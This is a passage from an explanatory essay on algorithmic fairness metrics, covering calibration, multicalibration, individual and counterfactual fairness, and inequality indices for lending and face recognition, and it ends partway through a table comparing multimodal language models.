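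The objection applies to other group metrics too. We can't infer Emily's own chance of suffering an error from the false positive rate for women, just as we can't infer her risk from calibration. Hu's argument therefore removes a supposed advantage of calibration without showing that calibration is irrelevant, and Hu leaves open whether calibration can be defended another way. Calibration can still be useful in practice. A judge who learned that the scores in the table were miscalibrated by sex would have good reason to read them differently for men and women, even without knowing anyone's exact risk.

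### Calibration for every group

Stewart proves that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for all groups, so requiring such calibration isn't a workable solution. The proof divides the population into one person and everyone else. In the group of one, the share that has the outcome is either 0% or 100%, so a calibrated score must be 0 or 1 and match that person's outcome. The same reasoning applies to each person in turn. Allowing small errors doesn't help much, because scores within five percentage points of being calibrated for every group must also be within five points of the truth for every person.

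This result is less damaging than it sounds, because it includes groups that nobody could identify before knowing the outcomes, such as all the people the algorithm gets wrong. Hedden defines calibration using expected shares instead of actual ones, so the coin labels are calibrated for any group that someone picks before the flips, even a group of one.

But problems can arise with ordinary groups too. Stewart constructs a population of six people, divided by race, gender and sexual orientation, for which no imperfect scores are calibrated in all three ways. In other cases, scores are calibrated for each trait separately but not for combinations of traits. Suppose that six loan applicants each have a score of two-thirds:

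| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 of 2 would repay | 1 of 1 would repay |
| White | 1 of 1 would repay | 1 of 2 would repay |

Two-thirds of the Black applicants would repay, as would two-thirds of the white applicants, the men and the women. But the score is too low for the Black woman and too high for the Black men on average. (This is Stewart's example without a seventh person, who scores zero.)

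A court case shows why such combinations matter. General Motors did not hire Black women before 1964, and all the Black women it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a later round of layoffs based on seniority. Five Black women sued, but the court said they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, not a combination of the two. It noted that the company had hired women before 1964, although those women were white.

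Stewart also shows that scores calibrated for the smallest combinations, such as Black women and white men, are automatically calibrated for the larger groups they make up. This is a reason to start with the combinations, although it may be harder to find scores that are calibrated for all of them.

### Multicalibration

In 2018, the computer scientist Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a practical version of this idea called multicalibration. The developer specifies a large family of groups, which can overlap, and requires the scores to be approximately calibrated for all of them. A program looks for a group in which people with a certain score have the outcome much more or less often than predicted. It corrects their scores and searches again. Each correction makes the scores more accurate on average, so the process eventually stops.

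In Hu's example, the program would find the gap between men and women, then raise men's scores from 80% to 92.5% and lower women's from 80% to 67.5%. This makes the scores slightly less calibrated by race, since 90% of Black men and 95% of white men have the outcome. But if the family contains only groups defined by race, age or sex alone, the scores are off by at most 2.5 points for any group. Emily's score is also closer to the 70% rate for young white women.

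Multicalibration can also detect the lender that ignored individual records in group B. If the family includes members of group B with good credit histories, the program might find that 80% of them would repay despite scoring 0.35, and raise their scores. This only works if the data include credit histories, so a lender that never collected them could pass the test.

Someone also has to choose the family of groups. One could include only socially or historically important groups, which are the ones Eva thinks an algorithm must treat fairly. But Stewart argues that nobody can settle in advance which groups those are. If a government began persecuting people born between nine and ten in the morning, for example, their hour of birth would matter. Including more groups requires more data, because even ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, many of which may contain only a few people.

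Hu accepts that multicalibration can make scores more accurate but denies that it solves the reference class problem. As long as predictions are imperfect, the scores will be miscalibrated for some groups, and adding more groups does not establish which one is right for Emily. Multicalibration also does not make error rates equal. The coin labels are calibrated for every group that anyone could choose before the flips, and the algorithm still makes twice as many mistakes in room B.

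## Treating similar people alike, and asking what would have happened otherwise

Group metrics compare averages, so a lender can satisfy them and still treat particular people badly. Two other families of metrics assess how individuals are treated. Individual fairness compares each person with others who are similar in ways relevant to the decision, while counterfactual fairness compares each person with themselves as they would have been in a different group.

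### The distance between two applicants

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define individual fairness with the condition

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d(x, y) is the distance between two people, from 0 if they are alike in every relevant way to 1 if they are completely different. M(x) is how the software treats person x, which may involve randomness, and D is the distance between two treatments. For loans, D is the difference between two applicants' chances of approval. If the applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

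Suppose Ana has a 55% chance of repaying a loan and Ben has a 45% chance, and the distance between them is the difference, 0.1. A lender with a threshold of 0.5 lends to Ana and refuses Ben. Their treatment differs by 1, ten times what the condition allows. The lender could comply by holding a lottery that gives Ana a 55% chance of a loan and Ben a 45% chance.

But a regulator might measure the distance differently. Perhaps Ben is less likely to repay only because his employer underpays him, and the regulator decides that this shouldn't count against him. The distance is then 0, and Ana and Ben must have the same chance of a loan. Or the regulator might decide that the two are completely different because the lender expects to profit from Ana and lose money on Ben. The distance is then 1, and the lender can keep its threshold. The facts about Ana, Ben and the loans are the same either way,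 so the moral question is entirely about how to choose the distance.

Dwork and colleagues recognise this and call justifying the distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want the distance to be public and open to debate, and expect that a regulator would usually impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. Once someone has chosen a distance, finding the most profitable rule that satisfies the condition is a standard optimisation problem. At least one rule always satisfies the condition, because the lender could treat everyone the same.

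One way to avoid choosing a distance is to require that nobody prefers someone else's treatment to their own. Ariel Procaccia's 2026 Harvard lecture notes, also called *Fairness in machine learning*, explain that this works for online adverts, because people want to see different things. It doesn't work for loans, because nearly every applicant wants one, so the lender would have to give everyone the same chance.

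### Learning the distance from human judgements

Researchers have tried to infer the distance by asking people to compare individuals. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use questions of the form "is person i more similar to j or to k?", which are easier to answer than questions about exact distances. They assume that the true distance has the form

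d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀK(x − y)),

where x and y are lists of numbers describing two people and K is a table of weights for the differences between them. Their program estimates K from the answers, and they prove that the estimate approaches the true K as the number of people grows, even if the experts sometimes make mistakes. Software that they trained to be fair under the estimated distance was almost equally fair under the true one, with a difference of less than 1% on all five datasets they highlight.

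However, Olson and colleagues generated the true distances at random and simulated the experts' answers. This tests whether the program can recover a distance that exists, but not whether real people share one. The assumption about the distance's form also matters, because sampling alone cannot guarantee that the condition holds for every pair of people, as *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out.

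Studies suggest that people agree only partly on who is similar and how alike their treatment should be. In *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026), ten annotators judged whether defendants in the COMPAS data were similar, across 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.55 for the Black pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs. Shah then asked 30 Black and 30 white respondents how far apart the risk scores of similar defendants could acceptably be. Agreement within each panel was lower, at 0.40 among Black respondents and 0.43 among white respondents. The typical acceptable gap was 0.039 for the Black respondents and 0.063 for the white respondents, but the study doesn't establish that the two populations differ.

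Satisfying several communities at once can require much larger score changes than satisfying any one of them. Suppose four people score 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. One community considers the first two people similar to each other, and also the last two, and allows a gap of at most 0.17 within each pair. Another community applies the same limit to the second and third people only. The lender can satisfy either community alone by changing scores by about 0.08. To satisfy both, it has to change some scores by about 0.25, because the limits now connect all four people in a chain. Shah proves that with n people, the change can be up to n − 1 times as large as for the most demanding community alone. Shah also calls combining communities' rules "a further normative choice".

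Shah also found an easy way to meet limits on score gaps without changing any decisions. Moving every score nine-tenths of the way towards 0.5 eliminated all the measured violations. In the loan example, this would turn scores of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.53 and 0.47. The same people would get loans, but the scores would be much less informative. Dwork and colleagues' original condition can prevent this workaround because it can apply to the decisions themselves.

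*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examines whether race, sex and age should count towards the distance between defendants. In the study, 234 people saw 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The two defendants in each pair had similar criminal records, but software had rated one low-risk and the other high-risk. Some participants saw only the criminal records, while others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age.

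Participants called opposite ratings for supposedly similar defendants fair more than half the time. The share was 54% when they saw only criminal records, 56% when they also saw race, 54% with sex and 58% with age, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Participants may not have considered the defendants similar, or may not have thought that similar defendants need similar ratings.

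Nguyen and colleagues therefore relied on legal and policy arguments to conclude that the distance should include age and sex but not race. If it included race, two defendants who differed only in race would no longer be at distance zero, so an auditor might not count opposite ratings for them as unfair. This is a good reason to leave race out, but it's a moral argument, not a finding from the participants' answers.

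### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

Dwork and colleagues connected their condition to demographic parity by proving that the largest gap in selection rates the condition allows between two groups is the "earthmover distance" between them. This is the smallest average distance one would have to move the members of one group to make its distribution match the other's.

In the loan example, half of group A and a quarter of group B score 0.8, and everyone else scores 0.2. If the distance between people is the difference between their scores, making group B's scores match group A's means raising a quarter of group B by 0.6, an average of 0.15 across the group. Under individual fairness, the lender's selection rates for the two groups may therefore differ by at most 15 percentage points. They differ by 25, so the lender fails individual fairness as well as demographic parity. The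 most accurate rule that satisfies individual fairness would lend to a random 60% of the people who score 0.8 and to nobody else, and accuracy would fall from 80% to 71%.

Individual fairness therefore implies roughly equal selection rates when the groups are similar, but allows large gaps when the groups differ greatly. Dwork and colleagues show how a lender could exploit this. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of the minority have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. The lender could show everyone with a low score an advert hostile enough to drive them away. It would lose most of its minority customers but only a small share of everyone else, while still treating people with similar scores alike.

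Some group metrics also require lenders to treat similar people differently. Under the lottery that equalised the lender's error rates, applicants who scored 0.8 had a 76% chance of a loan if they were in group A and a 100% chance if they were in group B. If only scores count, the distance between these applicants is zero, so the lottery violates individual fairness.

Dwork and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile the approaches. The first is to require equal selection rates and apply the similarity condition only within each group. The within-group condition would not be enough by itself because, as Shah notes, it would allow everyone in one group to score zero and everyone in the other to score one. The second way is to change the distance. If group B's members score lower because they had fewer opportunities, one could treat its strongest members as similar to group A's strongest members,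 even though their records differ. Individual fairness could then require equal selection rates.

So the two kinds of fairness conflict under some distances, and someone who loses a loan because of that conflict has a real complaint. But much of the disagreement is about which differences between people should count, rather than whether individuals matter more than groups.

### What would have happened in another group

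Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. In symbols, this requires

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. A is the protected trait, X is the rest of the person's record, and U stands for background factors that the trait does not affect. The subscript A←a′ means that we set the trait to a′ and let everything it causes change too. This is more demanding than editing the ethnicity on an application form, which would make no difference to software that doesn't read it.

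For example, suppose the causes of loan repayment form a chain:

ethnicity → neighbourhood → income → repayment

Skill also affects income, but ethnicity doesn't affect skill. Members of group A live in a richer neighbourhood and members of group B in a poorer one. A person's income is £20,000, plus £8,000 if they live in the richer neighbourhood, plus an amount that depends on skill. The lender gives applicants one point for every £1,000 of income and two points for an address in the richer neighbourhood. It lends to anyone with at least 37 points.

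Dana belongs to group B and earns £30,000, so she has 30 points and doesn't get a loan. Kusner and colleagues use three steps to work out what would have happened if she had belonged to group A:

1. Infer the background factors from her record. Her skill must add £10,000 to her income.
2. Change her ethnicity in the model, which also changes her neighbourhood.
3. Recalculate everything that follows. She would earn £38,000, have 40 points and get the loan.

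The refusal is therefore counterfactually unfair. The lender could avoid this by basing its decision on the £10,000 that comes from skill, which would be the same in either group.

Ignoring race is not enough to make a decision fair, and can even make it unfair. Kusner and colleagues imagine that aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge people of that race. If it also knows each driver's race, it can work out how strongly a red car indicates aggression.

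A perfect predictor can also be counterfactually unfair. If Dana would default on her current income but would have repaid on the higher one, a lender that correctly predicts her default and refuses her is still refusing her because of her ethnicity. Kusner and colleagues see this as an advantage of counterfactual fairness, because it stops lenders from passing on past injustice, but a loan she can't repay might not help her.

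### What the calculation assumes

The result depends on the causal model. If living in the richer neighbourhood added only £3,000 to income, Dana would have had 35 points in group A and still wouldn't have got a loan. An experiment that moved people between neighbourhoods could estimate the average effect, but nobody can observe what Dana herself would have earned in both. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, so the equations generally can't be disproved, even with experiments.

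One can assume less by using only information that the protected trait doesn't affect, but there may be hardly any. Kusner and colleagues faced this problem when they predicted first-year grades for 21,790 students at US law schools, because they believed that race and sex affected both earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They therefore predicted each student's earlier grades and exam scores from race and sex, and used only the differences between the actual and predicted values to predict first-year grades. This increased the typical error by about 5%, compared with using all the data. The experiment measures how much accuracy is lost by making the predictions fair if the causal model is right, but it doesn't test the model.

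This adjustment roughly compares each student with the average for their race and sex, so it relies on group averages again. One paper's title asserts that counterfactual fairness "is basically demographic parity", while the title of *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) denies it. The two criteria are close in models like Dana's. If skill has the same distribution in both groups, a lender that looks only at skill will select both groups at the same rate. But a lender could also satisfy demographic parity without counterfactual fairness, by choosing the most skilled people in group A and an equal share of the least skilled in group B.

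### Which causal paths are legitimate

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of the protected trait, while path-specific fairness rules out only effects along certain causal paths. Someone therefore has to decide which paths are acceptable. Dana's ethnicity affects her points through both her address and her income. The table shows what happens if we change her ethnicity but let the change act through only some of these paths.

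| Effects that change | Dana's points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | No loan |
| Address only | 32 | No loan |
| Income only | 38 | Loan |
| Address and income | 40 | Loan |

A bank might say that rewarding an address is wrong but considering income is legitimate, whatever caused that income. Dana would then have no complaint, because removing the effect of her address wouldn't get her a loan. But if it is also wrong to penalise her for an income that segregation reduced, the refusal is unfair. The causal model is the same under both views, so we can't use it to decide which is right.

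University admissions raise the same question. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a committee that accepts the effect of race on how well prepared students are, but not its effect on test scores through access to coaching or cultural bias in the test. At Berkeley, someone who considers the choice of department legitimate will look only for a direct effect of sex on admission, while someone who thinks the university should have made all departments equally accessible to women will also count the indirect effect through department choice. A judge applying conditional demographic disparity must likewise decide which influences are legitimate.

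### Whether race and sex can be causes

A deeper objection is that it may not make sense to change someone's race or sex while keeping everything about them that doesn't depend on it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that causal diagrams represent sex as a trait that exists by itself and then produces social effects. The diagrams also rely on modularity, the assumption that changing one causal link leaves the others unaltered. In the Berkeley diagram, for example, changing how sex affects the choice of department would not change its direct effect on admission.

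Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is a mistake because many of the supposed effects of sex are part of being a man or a woman in a particular society. If the same is true of ethnicity, and living in a poor, segregated area is part of belonging to group B, we cannot put Dana in group A and ask how her neighbourhood would change. They argue that we should first work out what makes up a social group, and then debate which ways of treating its members are wrong.

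Before that paper appeared, Kusner and colleagues had called it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which might be possible even if making them all at once is not. For example, researchers can change the name on a job application and see whether employers respond differently. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) adds that causal models make explicit the assumptions behind our intuitions about fairness.

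The experiments with names show that we can study the effects of perceived race without settling what race is. But they address a narrower question than counterfactual fairness does. Changing the name on Dana's application would show whether the lender reacts to her perceived ethnicity, but not how her ethnicity affected her income. The objection is therefore weakest for direct discrimination and strongest for the long causal chains that distinguish counterfactual fairness from ignoring race.

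### Worse results on every goal

Requiring counterfactual fairness could be harmful even with a correct causal model. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a college with limited places. Its decision makers want more graduates and may also want more diversity, but they disagree about how much diversity is worth. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if every decision maker prefers another available policy to it.

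They prove that policies satisfying counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness or a causal version of equalised odds are dominated in this way for almost every population. "Almost every" means that exceptions exist, but the chance of drawing one at random from a smooth distribution of populations is zero. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, the college could have had both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group by dropping these requirements and setting a suitable cut-off for each group.

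Even more strangely, counterfactual fairness required the college to admit everyone with the same probability. To see why, suppose the applicants with the best chance of admission have a 60% chance. The definition requires that they would have the same chance on average if their race were different. In that case, they might have had any test score, so 60% must be the average over everyone in the other group. Nobody's chance is above 60%, so everyone in that group must have a chance of exactly 60%. The same reasoning, applied to that group, shows that everyone in the first group also has a 60% chance.

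This argument has exceptions. If changing race would shift every applicant's test score by the same amount, the college could use separate cut-offs that differ by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues think real effects are rarely so uniform. If the college knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people by age but still couldn't use their test scores.

The theorem is a strong argument against using these definitions as targets if one cares only about graduates and diversity. But someone might think it wrong in itself for a college to penalise applicants for the effects of racism, and avoiding that wrong is not among the goals included in the theorem. The same paper proves a similar result for ordinary equalised odds, so the problem isn't specific to causal definitions. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* extends the argument and argues that the general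 point also holds for rules that allow small gaps. An auditor can still use a causal definition to look for discrimination without requiring the college to satisfy it exactly.

### Whether either could be the gold standard

A system can be fair without being counterfactually fair. If an illness is more common in women for biological reasons, a good diagnostic tool will give some women a different result from the one they would have had as men. Path-specific fairness can allow this, but only if someone decides that the biological path is legitimate.

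Individual fairness is more plausible than counterfactual fairness as a necessary condition, because it is hard to object to treating relevantly similar people alike. But it is plausible largely because it doesn't specify who counts as similar. If the similarity metric set the distance between any two different people to 1, any decisions would pass. Neither condition guarantees fairness, since a lender that refused everyone would satisfy both.

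They are also harder to use as default evidence than selection rates. A court would need an agreed distance or causal model before it could calculate anything, and the two sides would probably propose different ones. Both families therefore mostly restate the problem rather than solve it. Their advantage is that someone must write down which differences between people, or which effects of a protected trait, are acceptable, so others can challenge the choice.

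## Attempts to reduce fairness to one score

A bank choosing between credit models, or a government buying face recognition software, may want one number that ranks the options by fairness. The number could be the gap in results between two groups, or an index that combines the results for many people or groups. Either way, someone has to decide what to count and how to combine it, and different decisions can reverse the ranking.

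### Differences, ratios and refusals

A lender that approves 2% of applicants from group A and 1% from group B passes AIF360's test on differences but fails its test on ratios. If the auditor counts refusals instead of approvals, the rates are 98% and 99%, and the same lender passes both tests.

In the loan example, the difference between the groups is 25 percentage points whether one counts approvals or refusals. The ratio depends on the choice, since group B's approval rate is half of group A's, while its refusal rate is 1.5 times group A's.

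This matters because two lenders can swap places in a ranking. Suppose a high-street bank approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B, while a private bank approves 10% and 5%.

| | Difference | Approval ratio (B ÷ A) | Refusal ratio (B ÷ A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-street bank | 10 points | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Private bank | 5 points | 0.50 | 1.06 |

The private bank is fairer by the difference and the refusal ratio, but the high-street bank is fairer by the approval ratio, which the US four-fifths rule uses. The difference better shows how many people lose out, since closing the gap would give loans to 10 more people in every 100 from group B at the high-street bank and only 5 more at the private bank. The approval ratio better reveals unequal chances of something rare. When a lender refuses nearly everyone, the refusal ratio is close to 1 almost regardless of how the lender treats the groups.

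Any of these numbers can also be wrong by chance. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises the usual practice of calculating one figure and comparing it with a fixed threshold. With 100 applicants in each group, the lender's 25-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points. If each group had only 12 applicants, and six in group A and three in group B got loans, the gap would still be 25 points, but the margin would be about 37 points and the true gap could favour group B. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group, and a "no-power zone" for groups too small to support a conclusion. A ranking that didn't account for the margin of error could put one system above another because of a few applicants.

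### An index of unequal benefits

The generalised entropy index avoids comparing two groups at all. Economists use indices like it to measure income inequality, and in 2018 Till Speicher and colleagues proposed applying them to algorithms. It uses the benefits described earlier, from 0 for a false negative to 2 for a false positive. If bᵢ is the benefit of person i, μ the average benefit and n the number of people, the index, as Majumder and colleagues write it, is

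1/(nα(α − 1)) × Σ[(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1].

In the loan example, 160 people have a benefit of 1, 15 have 2 and 25 have 0, so μ is 0.95 and the index is 0.109 with α = 2.

The parameter α sets how much inequality at the bottom counts relative to inequality at the top. A lower α gives more weight to people with little or no benefit. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so one uses its limit, the Theil index, which is (1/n) × Σ(bᵢ/μ)ln(bᵢ/μ).

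Suppose a cautious lender assesses 100 people and refuses 10 who would have repaid, while a lenient lender lends to 30 who will default. Neither makes any other mistakes.

| | Index at α = 1 | Index at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious lender | 0.105 | 0.056 |
| Lenient lender | 0.058 | 0.062 |

The lenient lender is fairer at α = 1, but the cautious lender is fairer at α = 2. Choosing α therefore means deciding how bad it is to refuse a creditworthy person compared with lending to someone who will default, and the data does not determine that.

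The index is the exact sum of inequality between groups and inequality within them. The average benefit is 1 in group A and 0.9 in group B. If everyone had their group's average, the index would be 0.0014. This between-group part is only about 1% of the total, even though creditworthy people in group B are 23 percentage points less likely to get a loan than those in group A. It is so small because it compares average benefits, and in an average, a loan to someone who will default cancels out the refusal of someone who would repay.

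The total is also hard to interpret because it can rise when a lender's error rates are equalised. The lottery that gave the lender equal error rates would reduce the between-group part to 0.0010 but raise the total to 0.147, mainly because the lender would make more mistakes. Someone who ranked lenders by the total would conclude that the lottery had made this one less fair.

### Scores based on what decisions are worth to people

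Counting a loan that ends in default as the best possible result for the borrower is also odd. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) uses a more flexible approach, developed by Joachim Baumann and colleagues in 2023. The auditor states what each combination of decision and outcome is worth to the person, averages this value within each group, and turns the averages into a fairness score.

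For example, suppose a repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower and a refusal is worth 0. A default damages the borrower's credit record, so its value is negative.

| Cost of a default to the borrower | Average value, group A | Average value, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

The lender makes the same decisions in every row. If a default costs as much as a good loan is worth, group A does better. If it costs four times as much, the groups do equally well, and if it costs six times as much, group B does better because it received fewer loans.

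The common group metrics are special cases of this approach. Demographic parity follows if any loan is worth 1 and any refusal is worth 0. Equal opportunity follows from the same values if the average includes only people who would repay. An auditor who uses these metrics assumes that a loan is equally good for a borrower who repays and one who defaults.

Even after agreeing on the values, people may disagree about how to combine the group averages. An egalitarian minimises the difference between them. Someone who follows John Rawls's maximin principle maximises the average of the worst-off group. Others give extra weight to disadvantaged groups or require every group to reach some minimum. Suppose a default costs 1 and a competitor refuses everyone, so both groups get 0. The egalitarian ranks the competitor as fairer because its gap is 0, compared with 0.15 for the original lender, while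 the follower of Rawls ranks the original lender as fairer because its worst-off group gets 0.15 rather than 0.

Wilms and Heitz use such scores to find the decisions that give the decision maker the most value at each level of fairness. They prove that the best rules apply a cut-off to each person's chance of success, and that this cut-off may differ between groups. For some scores, the best rule selects people below the cut-off instead of above it, as can happen with predictive parity. The method is useful for checking whether a company could have achieved its goals with less inequality, but the answer depends on which score is used.

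### Whether a few metrics can stand for the rest

Researchers can also look for overlap among existing metrics rather than invent a better index. Majumder and colleagues sorted 26 classifier metrics into seven clusters and four dataset metrics into three, repeating each experiment 100 times. This work was needed because only 13 of the 60 recent papers they reviewed used more than five metrics, and they found no principled argument for which ones a paper should include.

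Some fairness metrics are mathematically equivalent. For example, the gap in false negative rates is always the gap in true positive rates with the sign reversed, so listing both in a toolkit adds no information. Other similarities are harder to predict, and Majumder and colleagues warn against relying on formulas to find duplicates because earlier research had found that metrics with similar definitions could behave differently on real data.

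They also found that some metrics hardly responded when a model's bias changed, especially those that compare inequality indices between groups. In the loan example, the between-group part of the entropy index was tiny despite a large gap in who got loans, which may explain the weak response. They recommend dropping such metrics.

One metric from each remaining cluster should show whether the others in that cluster are rising or falling. That is enough to shorten an audit or monitor one system over time, but not to rank systems, because metrics that usually move together can still disagree about a particular pair of systems. Majumder and colleagues accept that people would still have to decide how to trade off up to ten numbers, but they claim that arguing about ten metrics is easier than arguing about 30.

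### Combining gaps across groups and categories

Most real systems involve more than two groups, and many have more than two possible outcomes. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough: Standardizing Evaluation and Model Selection for Fairness Research in NLP*, discuss software that reads a biography and predicts the person's profession. They compare two models by their true positive rates for several professions and for groups defined by traits such as economic status. Each model does better on some of these rates and worse on others, so which one looks fairer depends on how one combines them.

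They divide this into two steps, first combining the groups within each profession and then combining the professions. At each step, most methods are versions of the generalised mean,

M_p = [(v₁^p + … + vₙ^p)/n]^(1/p),

where v₁ to vₙ are the numbers to combine. If p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p grows, the largest values count for more, until only the maximum matters.

Suppose one model has a 5-point gap between groups in each of four professions, and another has no gap in three of them and a 12-point gap in the fourth.

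| | Average (p = 1) | Quadratic mean (p = 2) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps of 5, 5, 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gaps of 0, 0, 0 and 12 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The second model is fairer by the average and less fair by the other two measures. An average may be reasonable if the same people face all four gaps, since a small disadvantage in one place can offset a larger one elsewhere. It is less reasonable here, because a surgeon does not benefit when the software is fair to teachers.

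Han and colleagues also distinguish measures of the gap between groups from measures of the worst-off group's score. In the loan example, the lender could close the gap in true positive rates by turning away more creditworthy people in group A until group A's rate also fell to 57%. A measure based on the worst-off group's score would show no improvement, because that group's rate would still be 57%.

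They mainly recommend that researchers report the metric, the unit and both methods of combining results, and give reasons for the last two. They also propose comparing techniques for reducing bias by the area under a curve of performance against fairness, so that researchers don't have to pick one point on the curve, which they had been doing inconsistently. Someone still has to choose which fairness metric to plot.

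### Fairness indices for face recognition

Face recognition is a good place to try to standardise a fairness index, because the task is narrow and testers know the right answers. To check someone's identity, the software calculates how similar two photos are and declares a match if the similarity is above a threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that it accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that it rejects. A false match can lead the police to arrest the wrong person, while a false non-match might stop someone from unlocking their phone.

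Tiago de Freitas Pereira and Sébastien Marcel of the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland introduced the Fairness Discrepancy Rate in *Fairness in Biometrics* (2020). Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed with the Inequity Rate in 2021. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, compared the two and proposed a third, the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability, or GARBE. All three give a weight w to false matches and 1 − w to false non-matches:

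- Fairness Discrepancy Rate = 1 − [w × (largest gap in false match rates) + (1 − w) × (largest gap in false non-match rates)]. A perfectly fair system scores 1.
- Inequity Rate = (highest ÷ lowest false match rate)^w × (highest ÷ lowest false non-match rate)^(1 − w). A perfectly fair system scores 1, and there is no upper limit.
- GARBE = w × (Gini coefficient of the false match rates) + (1 − w) × (Gini coefficient of the false non-match rates). A perfectly fair system scores 0.

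The Gini coefficient is another measure of income inequality. For groups with error rates x₁ to xₙ and average x̄, the version in GARBE is

G = [n/(n − 1)] × ΣΣ|xᵢ − xⱼ|/(2n²x̄).

Suppose two systems each serve two groups, and w is 0.5.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False match rates | 0.001% and 0.05% | 0.01% and 0.01% |
| False non-match rates | 2% and 2% | 2% and 4% |
| Fairness Discrepancy Rate (higher is fairer) | 0.9998 | 0.99 |
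| Inequity Rate (lower is fairer) | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| GARBE (lower is fairer) | 0.48 | 0.17 |

System 1 is 50 times as likely to falsely match members of one group as members of another. It still has the better Fairness Discrepancy Rate, because false matches are so rare that even a fiftyfold difference is very small in percentage points.

Howard and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They used NIST's error rates for 126 algorithms, tested on police mugshots of eight groups defined by race and sex. With equal weights, more than 95% of the Fairness Discrepancy Rates were between 0.9 and 1. False matches typically contributed half of the result only when their weight was at least 0.99, so a buyer who set that weight to 0.5 would in effect ignore them. The Inequity Rate didn't have this problem, but it is undefined if any group has no errors, which becomes more likely as testers divide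 people into smaller groups.

GARBE met all three criteria that Howard and colleagues set: both kinds of error should contribute sensibly, the scale should have clear reference points, and the index should still work when error rates are zero. These criteria concern how easy an index is to use and interpret, so meeting them doesn't show that GARBE ranks systems in the right moral order.

In some cases, the Gini coefficient is probably not a good measure of fairness. Howard and colleagues point out that if three groups have 5, 5 and 10 errors, the coefficient is 0.25, but merging the first two groups makes it 0. They recommend that testers state how they grouped people. The coefficient can also favor a system that has high error rates for more groups. Suppose one system has error rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 5% for four groups, and another has 1%, 5%, 5% and 5%. The largest difference and the largest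 ratio between groups are the same for both systems, but the Gini coefficient is 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so the second counts as fairer.

A system can also get a good fairness score without working well. Software that never declares a match, for example, has the same error rates for everyone. Howard and colleagues therefore plotted GARBE against overall accuracy and discarded every algorithm that another one beat on both, which left nine of the 126. Of the six with good overall accuracy, the most accurate wrongly rejected 0.22% of matching pairs and had a GARBE of 0.54, while the least accurate wrongly rejected 0.38% and had a GARBE of 0.37. They left the choice between these algorithms to the system's designers.

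### What happens when the indices disagree

The international technical standard for measuring how biometric systems perform across groups (ISO/IEC, 2024) covers several measures instead of settling on one index. For two groups, it covers the difference and the ratio. For more than two, it covers the Gini coefficient and the largest error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. Overall measures of equitability appear only in a non-binding annex. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10* lists a new project on the standard that began in January 2025, three months after the standard was published.

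Some researchers have nevertheless adopted one of the options as their main measure. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses the Gini coefficient and applies the same threshold to every group, as the standard recommends. It strongly discourages the older practice of giving each group the threshold that maximises accuracy for that group, which makes software look fairer than it would be in use.

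In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) show how much the choice between the options matters. They asked language models that can process images to rate how likely two photos were to show the same person. The table gives results for three of the models on one dataset, comparing false match rates across four ethnic groups. The overall error rate is measured at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common.

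| Model | Overall error rate | Largest difference | Largest ratio | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 5.1% | 2.0 points | 1.53 | 0.092 |
| Idefics3-8B | 11.2% | 3.3 points | 1.40 | 0.064 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 33.7% | 10.3 points | 1.35 | 0.059 |

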